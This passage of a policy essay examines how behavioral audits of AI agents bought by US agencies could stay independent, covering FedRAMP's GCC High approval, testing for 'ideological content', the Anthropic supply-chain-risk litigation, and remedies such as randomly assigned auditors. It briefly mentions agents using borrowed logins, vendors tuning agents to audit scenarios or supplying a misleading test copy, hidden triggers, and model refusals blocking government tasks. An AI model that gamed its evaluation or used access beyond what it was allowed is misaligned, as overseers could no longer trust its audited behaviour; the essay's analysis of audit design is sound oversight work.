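Rogers had personal reasons to want GCC High authorized. She had won praise for modernizing the department's technology, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have borne more of the blame for a serious hack. It would also have been costly and difficult for the department to stop using the product. The department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centers, and it may well have been right.

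The officials who sign for the benefits agent would be in a similar position, especially once the agency's caseworkers had moved to other jobs. The chief AI officer who certifies the pilot, the person who accepts the high-impact risk and the authorizing official all work for an agency head who may have promised faster payments. If the agency hires the auditor, the agency controls the auditor's pay instead of the vendor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract might describe six misused logins as a minor configuration problem.

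This pressure probably matters more now than it did in 2020. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Agencies know their own needs best, but this leaves the decision with the organization that wants the product. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 White House memo on FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the public expects FedRAMP to protect its data and not to act as a "paper-pusher".

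### Political content in the tests

A government that can test AI agents for any behavior can also test them for political views. The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the executive order behind the "unbiased AI principles", argues that ideological bias in a model can distort the quality and accuracy of its output. The order, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but says it must not buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

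This is a reasonable rule for buyers. If the benefits agent misstated the eligibility rules to suit its developer's politics, it would be defective whichever party was in power. The order also acknowledges technical limits and allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*.

But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. A test written to enforce the order could check thoroughly for that slant and miss the opposite one, and a later administration could reverse which slant the test targets.

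GSA dropped most of the order's language from its final AI clause but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who also spoke to Will, thought an administration could still use the clause to push a vendor toward its agenda, though less easily than under the drafts. GSA answered that it had been "highly collaborative" and that the revised clause reflected this.

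Even officials acting in good faith would find the phrase hard to apply. Suppose the benefits agent denies a claim and tells the claimant she can file a discrimination complaint. One official might call this accurate information about her rights, and another might call it unsolicited ideological content.

A transcript shows whether an agent used a borrowed login. An agency could screen proposed tests by giving the same 200 transcripts to reviewers with opposing political views and adopting only definitions that they almost always apply the same way. For example, the reviewers might agree on 198 transcripts when checking for borrowed logins but on only 140 when judging ideology. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, where it could define the phrase or remove it.

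Leaders can also interfere by leaving a test out. An administration that disliked the subject could drop the comparison of claimants with different surnames, and a right to test wouldn't prevent that. An audit also wouldn't protect a vendor from suspension, because GSA has the right to suspend a model "at any time", whether or not the model has failed a test.

### The Anthropic designation

The government's dispute with Anthropic shows how a disagreement over limits on an AI model's use can lead to a ban. Many of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Defense Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful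 uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying Claude wasn't safe for those uses.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He formally designated it in early March under two laws.

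The government's case begins with the military's need to know that a model built into its operations will do what commanders ask. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from performing government tasks more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. The court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation, and upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25.

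The California court had ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. Judge Rita Lin struck down the parallel designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

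The courts may have split partly because they were applying different laws. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the appeals case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, which more easily fits an American company that limits its own model. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading and that Congress's words describe different threats.

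Both laws also require a finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and a behavioral audit could be such a measure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. Anthropic can't see or change the model afterwards. The government did not explain in its record why such testing would fail to reveal hidden biases or changes in behavior.

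An evaluator could, for example, give the model 3,000 lawful military tasks and count the refusals. Tests can't rule out a hidden trigger, as the government could point out. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the argument would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

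The government's other conduct weakens its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to provide its services under a law for essential suppliers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that officials were defending the designation while trying to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since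 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

The dispute affected civilian agencies too. GSA immediately removed Anthropic's models from its USAi service, and Veterans Affairs suspended access within days. If the benefits agent had run on Claude, its agency would have had to find another model at once. A three-week audit of the replacement would have left staff with about 69,000 cases, so the agency would have been tempted to skip it.

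A company that has watched a competitor lose federal business over its model's limits has less reason to disclose what its own agent refuses to do. Auditors who depend on federal work may become similarly cautious about findings the administration won't like.

### What could keep the audit independent

Each remedy addresses some of these pressures, and several make another one worse.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost or weakness |
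|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned auditors, paid from a common fund | Vendors and agencies that choose a lenient auditor | Someone has to run the list and can bias it |
| Random re-audits | Auditors who soften their findings | About $56,000 each |
| Undisclosed scenarios | Vendors that tune an agent to the test | Constant rewriting, and room for hidden political tests |
| Published results | Agencies and leaders who ignore a finding | Some details could help attackers |
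| No wide use before the audit ends | Agencies that become dependent too early | Delay |
| False Claims Act liability | Vendors that lie | Slow cases that need proof of knowledge |
| Inspector general review | Agencies that excuse their own tools | Recommendations only |

The best evidence on who should assign and pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured a sample of the results. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

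Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so it is hard to know how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution from a smokestack can also be measured on a given day, whereas an agent's failure rate depends on the scenarios used to test it. But vendor-paid assessors have the same conflict of interest.

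An office outside the purchasing agency could choose auditors for AI agents at random from a list of qualified firms and pay them from a fund that all agencies contribute to. At the rate in NIST's budget, first audits of 100 high-risk agents would cost about $5.6 million. The office would need public criteria for the list, or political leaders could fill the list with friendly firms.

Suppose an auditor does 20 audits a year and softens the findings in five. If the office repeats two of the 20 at random, it has a 45% chance of picking at least one of the softened audits. If it repeats four, the chance rises to 72%.

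Two honest auditors can still get different results by chance. If the first found two misused logins in 1,260 runs and the second found five, the difference could easily be luck. With seven failures in total and no real difference between the audits, the second auditor would find five or more about 23% of the time. If the second found 15, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of a gap at least that large is about 1 in 850.

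Keeping the scenarios secret makes it harder for vendors to tune their agents to the audit, but it also lets political leaders hide a loyalty test among them. The agency should publish the definition of each failure and the threshold. An inspector general or a court could hold a sealed copy of the scenarios and check that each one tests a published behavior. If the agency replaced a third of its 1,300 scenarios each year, and each took half an hour to write and check, the work would take about 220 hours a year.

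FedRAMP put its doubts about GCC High in a report for agencies, and the public learned of them from journalists 15 months later. A short public finding with the failure rate, the threshold and the official's decision would have made the doubts harder to ignore. Such a finding would also help a vendor that passed its audit and then lost its contract for political reasons.

Barring wide use before the audit ends is the remedy that most directly addresses what happened with GCC High. The benefits agency could limit its agent to 3,000 supervised claims until it has the finding. The rule should also discourage delay on both sides. The pilot would end if the vendor failed to supply its transcripts within 60 days, but would continue at the same size if the auditor was late. Staff would have to process the remaining claims for a few more weeks, so claimants would wait longer than necessary if the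 agent is faster and just as accurate.

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and insiders who report the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the law against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. ProPublica reports that in a separate criminal case, prosecutors allege that a former Accenture employee hid a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's "true state" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

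A vendor of AI agents could similarly deceive an auditor through the test copy. The contract could require the vendor to certify that the copy matches the real product and that the vendor hasn't trained the agent on the agency's scenarios, which would make a lie easier to prove.

The law would do little about a vendor that supplies vague or incomplete evidence, since that isn't necessarily a false claim. The Justice Department decides whether to pursue a case, but it may also use the vendor's product, as it did with GCC High. There is no public sign of a case over GCC High.

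*Inspector general review.* Inspectors general don't answer to the office that wants the tool, but managers can reject their conclusions, as they did with the Small Business Administration's fraud detection pilot. Most inspectors general probably lack staff who can run a behavioral evaluation, so they would need help from the common pool of auditors.

Inspectors general are also not fully protected from political pressure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. GAO works for Congress, so it is better placed to review audits in which the White House has an interest, such as tests for ideological content. GAO could compare results for vendors the administration favors with results for vendors it has criticized, and check whether both groups faced the same scenarios and thresholds.
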